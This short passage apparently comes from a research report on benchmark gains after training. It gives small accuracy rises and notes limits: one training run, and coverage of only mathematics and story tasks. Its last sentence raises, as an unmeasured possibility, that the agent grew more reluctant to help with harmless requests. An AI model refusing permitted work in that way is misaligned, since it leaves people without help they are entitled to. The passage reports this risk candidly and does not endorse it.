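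Accuracy rose on all four unrelated benchmarks, by 3.7 points on school mathematics, 2.6 on harder mathematics, 2.4 on a story-completion task and 3.3 on competition problems. The last rise is one more problem solved out of 30. The tests used one model from a single training run, so the variation in scores between runs is unknown. They also cover only mathematics and stories, so they don't measure whether the agent became more reluctant to help with other harmless requests.
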